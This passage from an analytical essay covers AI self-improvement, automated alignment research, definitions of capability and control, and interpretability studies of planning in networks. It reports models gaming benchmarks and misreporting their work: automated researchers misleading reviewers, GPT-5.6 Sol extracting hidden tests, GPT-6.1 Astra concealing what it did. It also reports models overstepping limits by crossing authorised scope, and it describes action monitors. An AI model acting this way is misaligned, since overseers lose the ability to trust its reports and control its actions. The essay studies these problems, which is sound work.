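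Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several AI companies are now pursuing recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet." In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its Claude models do.

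The figures use a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads": it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

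Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as saying that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset of AI R&D work". These estimates are self-reported and based on internal records such as Slack messages.

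People supervise this work partly through other software. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human.

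Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic study in which agents still spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Even so, by August the interactive agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees.

These figures show a route to more capable AI in which a model does a large share of the work on its successor one task at a time, with people choosing the tasks, and never faces the decision that Gans and Salib describe. They do not test Salib's plateau, which concerns AIs that can improve themselves without people and have some say in whether to do so. They also do not show whether any agent would have preferred not to help, because they count what agents did and what monitors blocked.

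### AIs that align other models

Developers who use AIs to build successors could also use them to align those successors. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and Anthropic says that they outperformed human researchers. In a larger study published that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in other models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking.

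For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared the results. A method's score on each test was the proportion of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across several tests, so it fell to zero if any one test showed no improvement.

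Chen and colleagues rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. They also barred the agents from using test data or copying behaviour from a stronger model. The ban on copying matters here because an AI aligning a system more capable than itself has no stronger model to copy. Most of the successful training data came from the target model's own answers.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better on nearly all the problems in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through awkward conversations.

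For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In the experiment closest to the successor problem, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. They score 156 and 158 respectively on a general index of capability. Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and it could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72%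 for the released Opus 4.8.

That is an impressive result for so little data, and it is some evidence that an AI can influence the alignment of a more capable one. But the score probably overstates how well the method works. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 searched for data that would raise the Petri score itself. The early Opus 4.8 had also already received some alignment training. And a two-point lead is much smaller than the one in Salib's argument, where the successor could outwit its maker.

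Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would probably want a lot of that training to make a successor more capable. Some failures are also too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues worry that harder failures may appear only over days of work, which would make alignment research slower than capability research.

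The automated researchers did not always stick to the task either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from a cheating attempt, but they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

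In all these experiments, people chose the goals and wrote the tests. Salib's AI1 would have to pass on its own goal, which it may be unable to state. It could build a test from its past choices and train AI2 until AI2's answers matched them. But an AI that values bending and one that values casting might give the same answers to every question about paperclips until a mould became available.

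## What counts as capability when intended and pursued goals differ

Whether a highly capable system must control its optimisers depends on what "capable" means. A research manager that skilfully writes flattering reports succeeds by its own standard but fails by the laboratory's, so we have to choose a standard before calling it capable. The same problem arose in an older dispute about AI.

### The fallacy of dumb superintelligence

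In 2012 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to a popular kind of cautionary tale in which people tell a superintelligent AI to make humans happy, and it decides to put everybody on a dopamine drip. The AI can outwit the whole human race, yet it believes its plan will make people happy even while everyone tells it otherwise. Loosemore called such an AI a "dumb superintelligence" and thought the idea incoherent.

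To stop people from switching it off, an AI has to understand a great deal about what they know, what they want and how they will react. Happiness is similarly subtle, because people expect a say in what makes them happy, they change their minds about it, and some don't want too much of it. Loosemore saw no reason to expect a machine to cope brilliantly with the first set of subtleties and fail completely with the second. He objected that the tales confined the AI's stupidity to a single subject, and he thought their tellers owed an explanation of how that could happen. He did not claim that an AI too dumb to understand an order to be friendly must be too dumb to be dangerous.

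Rob Bensinger replied in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) that the AI might understand the instruction perfectly and still pursue something else. A superintelligence could work out what people meant, probably better than they could themselves, but intelligence alone would not make it want to act on that understanding.

Bensinger's argument depends heavily on timing. Designers have to give an AI its goal while it is still a "seed" that can't understand complicated human wishes. By the time it can understand them, it already has a goal, and it will judge any proposed change by that goal. Designers could tell the seed to adopt better values once it was clever enough to find them, but they would have to define "better", and a mistake in that definition would affect everything the AI later became.

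In a later exchange, Loosemore imagined a superintelligent gardener that has to pick some strawberries. A fault in its planner leads it to conclude that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener knows that this will turn the strawberries to charcoal, and it can hear the people in the kitchen protesting. If it goes ahead anyway, Loosemore argued, it is acting as though its planner could never be wrong, despite massive evidence that the planner has just gone wrong. He found it ludicrous to expect this of a superintelligence, which could at least switch to a safe mode.

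This is convincing if the gardener wants edible strawberries, because the charcoal shows that the plan is bad by the gardener's own standard. If the gardener only wants to get strawberries off the plants as fast as possible, the charcoal is not evidence of a mistake, and it learns from the protests only that the cooks want something different. The example therefore shows that a capable system should notice faults in its planning, but not that it should notice, or mind, having a goal that people dislike.

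Another participant in the exchange observed that the two sides had different machines in mind. Loosemore assumed that everything the AI knows shapes everything it does, including how it interprets its goals. His critics assumed that the goals sit in a separate component and that knowledge affects only how the AI pursues them. Each side's conclusion follows fairly well from its own assumption.

### Using what an AI understands

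The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived Loosemore's phrase at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI risk. Her example was an AI that, when asked to fix climate change, decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be "smarter than humans in all respects" and still not understand why people made the request.

In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, agrees with Bensinger that understanding a request doesn't make an AI want to carry it out. But he thinks alignment researchers were too quick to conclude that an AI's understanding is of no help. They had expected AI to improve so suddenly that designers would have to set its goal before it learned anything. Deep networks have instead improved at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level. Developers can therefore pause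 training when the network already understands a good deal about human values but isn't yet dangerous, and direct its goals at something it understands.

Herd gives three examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a limited number of a model's answers, and the model generalises well from those judgements because it has already learned a lot about language and people. The developer of an agent built on a language model can write the goal in plain English. For an AI designed more like a brain, the researcher Steve Byrnes has proposed getting the system to represent a concept such as human flourishing, recording which internal units become active, and setting the part that evaluates plans to assign value to those units.

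Herd doesn't consider human feedback promising on its own and expects all these methods to give only a loose initial alignment. He leaves open whether this alignment would last through further learning, self-modification or unfamiliar circumstances. His argument weakens Bensinger's point about timing, since the designers no longer have to describe human values to a machine that knows nothing about them. But a goal written in English works only if the network is disposed to do what the words mean.

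Recent tests show that this disposition can be unreliable even when a model has the relevant understanding. The UK's AI Security Institute put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, through simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026), Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it kept attacking simulated targets after the testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

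The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that Astra might have acted this way because it knew it was in a simulation. Still, a model that recognises a limit and crosses it is close to what Bensinger described. The excuses may mean that the limit influenced Astra somewhat, but not enough to stop it.

### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Understanding the intended goal and pursuing it can combine in four ways. For the research manager, they look like this:

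| | Pursues what the laboratory wants | Pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| Understands what the laboratory wants | Finds out whether the coating protects the pipes | Knows that the laboratory wants the truth, but writes whatever will please it |
| Misunderstands what the laboratory wants | Tries to help, but thinks the laboratory wants a summary of earlier studies | Looks for the most-cited view, with no idea that anyone wanted anything else |

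Loosemore attacked the idea of an otherwise brilliant AI that misunderstands people and pursues something else, while Bensinger warned about an AI that understands people and pursues something else anyway. Both could be right, since it may be incoherent for a superintelligence to misread a simple request but coherent for it to disregard one.

The manager that tries to help and summarises the wrong thing is harder to classify, because in one sense it isn't pursuing what the laboratory wants. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He gives the example of an AI that buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it has the right motive, and treats its ignorance of the user's preference as a matter of competence.

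On this view, greater competence should correct misunderstandings without changing motives. As the helpful manager learns more about the laboratory, it will stop summarising earlier studies and test the coating. The manager that looks for the most-cited view will also learn that the laboratory wants the truth, but it may carry on as before. The same applies to the optimisers inside a system. A coder that understands precisely which analysis the manager wants can more easily provide it, and can also more easily guess what the checker will look for.

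Christiano notes that the distinction blurs for very weak systems. If an assistant can't even recognise the person it works for, it may make no sense to ask whether it is trying to do what that person wants. But any system that might seriously be considered highly capable should be well past that stage.

### Four ways to define capability

Even if understanding is part of competence, it is still unclear which goal competence should be measured against. Four definitions differ on this, and two versions of the research manager show how. One, the flatterer, wants to please the laboratory and keeps all its helpers working towards that aim. The other, the dupe, wants to know whether the coating works, but its coder regularly gets faulty programs past the checker.

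Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it by the reward that the agent collects:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here *π* is the agent's way of choosing actions, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. The length of that program also depends on the programming language.

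The weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments. The first takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8, and it rewards reports that the laboratory likes. The second takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32, and it rewards reports that are correct. The flatterer earns 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. An honest manager with reliable helpers earns 0.6 and 0.9. The flatterer's score is 0.9/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.125, and the honest manager's is about 0.103. If the description lengths were swapped, the honest manager would score about 0.131 and the flatterer about 0.078.

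The ideal agent under this definition would flatter or tell the truth depending on which earned more reward. An agent with a fixed goal of its own does badly in any environment that rewards something else, unless it pursues the reward as a means to that goal. So the formula measures an agent's willingness to do whatever earns reward, as well as its skill.

A second definition counts a system as capable if it succeeds at its own goals. *Doom doubts* relies on it when describing a superintelligence as something that gets things done as planned. The flatterer easily meets this definition, but the dupe does not. The definition suits people who worry about dangerous AI, because a system that reliably achieves its goals is dangerous if those goals are wrong.

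The definition of capability has to require success at a wide range of difficult goals. Otherwise, a manager that wanted only to hand in a blank page would count as capable because it would succeed every time. An observer also has to identify the goal independently of the results. Someone who inferred the dupe's goal from its output would conclude that it wanted faulty analyses and always got them.

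Customers usually take capability to mean success at the intended task, which is also what most benchmarks try to measure. Neither manager does well by this definition, since the flatterer gives the right answer only when it is welcome. A laboratory can use this definition to decide whether to use the manager, but it could mislead people about what the manager might do in other circumstances. A laboratory that judged the flatterer by its poor science could be surprised by how well the flatterer campaigned to keep its funding.

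In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a definition that avoids this problem. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. On this definition, the flatterer can be an excellent scientist even if it never does honest science. The main difficulty is saying what it means for a language model to try, and Harding and Sharadin develop a version of the idea that evaluators can apply.

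An old philosophical objection to accounts of this kind is that someone may be unable to try. If training had left the flatterer unable even to consider writing a report that the laboratory would dislike, it would be odd to say that it could write one.

The dupe raises the different question of who has to try. The manager is already trying and failing, but the coder isn't trying, and the system as a whole might succeed if both did.

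### Whether it could have done better

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, applies the same idea in a test for misalignment. The test counts a model as intent misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it could have produced the preferred output and can tell when the user wants it. These two conditions exclude failures caused by inability or honest misunderstanding.

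An evaluator can show in several ways that a model could have done better. The evaluator might get the preferred output by rewording the prompt or by training the model a little further, using far less data than its original training required. The method has to draw out an ability the model already has, not add a new one.

In one experiment, researchers showed Codex some examples of code and then asked it for a new program. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were clean, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model. Anyone who had tested Codex only on the buggy prompts would have underestimated its ability, especially that of the largest models.

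Codex's training had rewarded it for predicting what code comes next, and buggy code tends to follow buggy code, so it did not need a hidden plan to behave like this. The experiment is still a clear early case of a model that became more capable while the gap between what it could do and what it did grew.

The test can also help diagnose failures in parts of a system. When the dupe receives a faulty analysis, the coder might be unable to do the statistics, or it might be able to but be trying to satisfy the checker instead. If a small change to the coder's instructions produces a correct analysis, the coder probably already had the skill. If no change does, the manager may need a better coder more than better control.

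### When control is required by definition

The status of the control requirement differs greatly across the four definitions of capability. *Doom doubts* moved between a causal claim and a claim about what a word means, and the definition chosen largely determines which claim a defender is making.

| Definition of capability | The flatterer | The dupe | Is the control requirement true by definition? |
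|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across environments | Capable where flattery earns reward | Capable where faults cost no reward | No |
| Success at its own goals | Capable | Not capable | Nearly |
| Success at the intended task | Not capable | Not capable | Nearly |
| Success if it tried | Capable | Depends on whether the coder has to try too | No |

If capability means success at the system's own goals, a system whose parts keep wrecking its plans is by definition not capable, and no experiment could show otherwise. This does not quite establish that a capable system must control its parts, because it can also protect its plans with time limits, narrow channels and majority votes, which leave the parts' goals unchanged. The control requirement is true by definition only if the plan includes good conduct by the parts. In that case, a system that achieves its other aims despite a disloyal coder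 has not fully carried out its plan.

Whether the intended task requires control also depends on how the task is defined. A laboratory that asks only for a correct answer about its pipes does not care about the coder's aims. If it asks for a correct answer from helpers that all follow their instructions, control is part of the task, so a system without it cannot succeed.

Defenders of the requirement have another reason to be wary of this definition. If a system counts as capable only when it does what people intend, then no capable system can have the wrong goal, and the definition rules out a problem that makes up a large part of AI safety.

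Under the reward definition, whether a highly capable AI must control the optimisers inside it is a question of fact. The formula depends only on how an agent behaves, so a system that controls its optimisers and one that doesn't get the same score if they always act alike, but they may not. If corner A still gave rewards after training, the deceptive robot on the grid would collect only two of the five available, though an evaluator who stopped at the end of training would have given it full marks. Whether uncontrolled optimisers lose much reward therefore depends on how often they get a chance to pursue their own goals, as the robot did, and how much reward they lose when they do.

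The conditional definition can make the requirement false almost by definition. If every part has to try before the system's ability counts as tested, the test excludes any conflict between the parts, and even the most disorderly system could qualify as capable. If only the manager has to try, whether the requirement holds is again a question of fact, which depends on how much the helpers' other aims reduce what the manager can achieve. As with an inner search that takes over its host, people need to say which system they are calling capable.

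A test of whether a highly capable AI must control the optimisers inside it should therefore measure capability without considering how those optimisers behave, and measure control separately. If the measure of capability already included control, the requirement would be true by definition.

### Scoring a model that cheats

An evaluator who has to publish a number must choose a definition of capability. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 as intended, cheats on 30 and fails the other 20. It scores 50% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 71% (50 out of 70) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

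Counting cheating as failure measures success at the intended task, where the rules are part of the task. Counting it as success measures something like reward. Discarding those attempts looks like a way to find out what the model would do if it tried, but it works only under a particular assumption. If the model could have completed a share *q* of the 30 tasks honestly, its score with honest effort would be

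$$50\% + 30\% \times q,$$

which could be anything from 50% to 80%. Discarding the 30 tasks gives the right answer only if *q* is 5/7, the model's success rate on the tasks where it didn't cheat. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, *q* is lower than that and 71% is too generous.

METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other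 public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is more than twenty times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Whether Sol looks slightly behind its rivals or far ahead of them therefore depends on how testers treat cheating.

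METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the huge interval. It based its overall judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was probably not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

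The 270-hour figure is still informative, because finding hidden source code and smuggling exploits into a submission both take skill, though not the skill the tasks were meant to test. A company hiring a programmer would care about the lowest figure, while someone worried about break-ins would want to know more about the highest. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the gap between the figures depends partly on that wording.

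None of this shows whether a part of Sol had departed from the goals of the whole, or whether the whole model was aiming at a high score. But it does show how benchmark results can mislead anyone who uses them to test the control requirement. Suppose two models could each complete 80 of 100 tasks honestly, but one cheats on 30 of those 80. If cheating counts as failure, the honest model scores 80% and the other scores 50%. A researcher who compared many such models would find that the well-behaved ones scored higher, and might conclude that good behaviour makes a system capable, even though the scoring rule had produced the whole difference.

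METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large set of measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

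The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

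This matters for the word "generally" in "highly and generally capable". A research manager could analyse a week of pipe measurements faultlessly and still choose experiments that nobody needed. The definitions of capability are also likely to diverge most on judgement tasks. When a task has a good automatic check, a model can earn the reward only by doing what was intended. Judgement tasks lack such a check, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion of the work, and a model can improve that opinion without improving the work.

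### How much of its ability a model uses

Another approach is to measure ability and effort separately. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. They set models tasks with toy blocks that involve gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. To build a tall tower, for example, a model may first have to measure the blocks, perhaps several times because the measurements are imprecise.

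They first test a model on each subtask separately. From those results they predict how well it would do on the full task if it used all its abilities, and they compare the prediction with what it actually does. In outline, the measure is

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score from random choices}}{\text{predicted score} - \text{score from random choices}}.$$

If random choices would earn 20 points and a model's separate abilities predict a score of 80, but it earns 50, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weaker model with a predicted score of 40 that earns 40 would have a goal-directedness of 1, despite its lower score.

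Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Prompts urging the model to try harder made only a moderate difference.

So models could fall well short of their abilities even on simple tasks, where they had no obvious rival goal. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that is pursuing a different goal from one that stops too early. It may also count a lack of skill as a lack of effort, because combining several subtasks into one piece of work is itself a skill. A manager with an excellent coder, searcher and checker might produce poor reports because it can't coordinate them, even though all three do their work exactly as intended.

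Still, something like this could provide the separate measurements that the control requirement needs. A researcher could test each of the manager's helpers alone, predict how well they should do together, and measure how far the real projects fall short. Conflicting goals would be one possible explanation for the shortfall, and the test for intent misalignment could help check whether they are the cause.

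### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had improved by one definition of capability and got worse by another. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, it had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue a task without asking for permission, and in some cases it reached for outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

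The model had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where an AI stops before it has finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance between persistence and restraint was difficult to find. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use, but some obstacles are there because somebody wanted to stop it. An agent that gets past every obstacle is more goal-directed if the goal is just to finish the task, but less so if the goal includes the user's limits.

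Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor depends on the same choice. OpenAI avoided the problem by treating task completion and respect for limits as separate results, and did the same with GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model it released in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) lists Terra's benchmark scores and reports separately that Terra is more likely than the model it replaced to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations.

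The developer's decision to withhold the model gives some support to the idea that poor control holds a system back, since an unreleased model gets fewer hard problems to work on. But people imposed that restriction, and the model's ability to finish complex tasks had increased. The incident also concerns a whole model that overstepped its users' limits. Such a model could have perfect control over its own sub-agents, and that control might let it overstep those limits more effectively.

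Greater capability also doesn't seem to make this kind of behaviour inevitable. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as meant to be its most capable model for complex professional projects. The security company Gray Swan then compared how often leading models cheat for a higher score. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 test scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

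Cheating for a score and exceeding one's authority are different faults, so the low cheating rate doesn't establish that OpenAI had fixed the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It does mean that a model near the top of the field can cheat very rarely on a test where other leading models cheat most of the time. A developer's training choices probably account for much of that difference, which a single capability score would hide.

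## What experiments have found inside trained networks

The dispute over control rests on two assumptions, that advanced systems contain optimisers and that an optimiser can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers have tested both, at first mostly on small game-playing networks and more recently on language models.

A network might play well from stored habits, without any search, so good performance doesn't prove that it contains an optimiser in the strict sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Researchers therefore look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. If a probe can predict the network's later moves, the activations contain information about those moves. But networks contain plenty of information that they never use, so researchers also alter the activations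 and check whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they have shown only that the network uses a plan. They still need evidence that it compares alternatives to show that it searches, and they have to find what it scores those alternatives by to show that it has an objective.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Nobody had given it a planning procedure or a model of how the game works.

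For each square of the board, the researchers' probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Together, these predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that would not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, its plans improved.

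Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. When the researchers wrote the long route into its activations, it solved the level by the long walk 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered, and by the long push 56% to 81% of the time. Random changes of similar size produced the long walk about 30% of the time and the long push at most 32%. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on internal plans, and fairly good evidence of a search. Bush and colleagues did not identify a separate objective.

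Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network stores its plan in groups of activations called path channels. Each channel has one value per square, and a high value means, for example, "push a box right from here". Other parts of the network extend each path a little at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over. When a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

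Erasing the contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the network's success rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agent-like mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They argue that the path channels also work as a learned measure of how good each move is, which differs from the training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not account for the length of a route. The network still tends to choose short routes because shorter paths reach the target first as they grow. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

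The preference for short routes is benign, but it complicates the idea of controlling an inner optimiser by reading its objective. It comes from how the search runs, so an overseer who read only the learned scores would miss it.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. On its own, the network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

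"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes how researchers made a small change to each chess position, such as adding a piece, and copied the network's activations for one square from the changed position into the original. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the activations for that square had held important information. One important square was where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, interfering with that square had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50% chance of the right move to 13%. Interfering with the most sensitive of the other squares would have reduced it only to about 37%. This comparison leaves out the square the researchers had changed and the square of the immediate move, which matter for obvious reasons. A probe also identified the player's following move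 with 92% accuracy.

So the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies a lot with the position.

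### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, but it may represent a later word before reaching it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line is about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model ends the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found internal features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", that became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed one of these features and inserted another, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it. Making the same change elsewhere in the text had no effect.

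In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words to suit. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after which a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and making them five times as strong helped medium-sized models that had been getting it wrong. On couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

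*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can easily mislead. The study examined how three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, write couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, doing so 63% of the time at the best layer. The other models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and what the probe had found at the line break had almost no influence on their writing.

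*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because a model that looks back at "grab it" whenever it needs the rhyme could still be preparing for it, even if it never stores a plan at the line break.

A planned rhyme is an aim of a kind, but it lasts for only one line, so these studies offer little support for a lasting inner goal. Hanna and Ameisen warn, however, that unspoken planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. Their negative results are also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than Qwen-3 and can also plan in writing.

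### Learning as an inner optimisation

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The 2022 paper *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* proposes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this by running a form of gradient descent on the examples while they process the prompt.

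Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks what goes with 3. One way to answer is to look for a multiplier *w* that makes *wx* close to *y* in every example, by reducing the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

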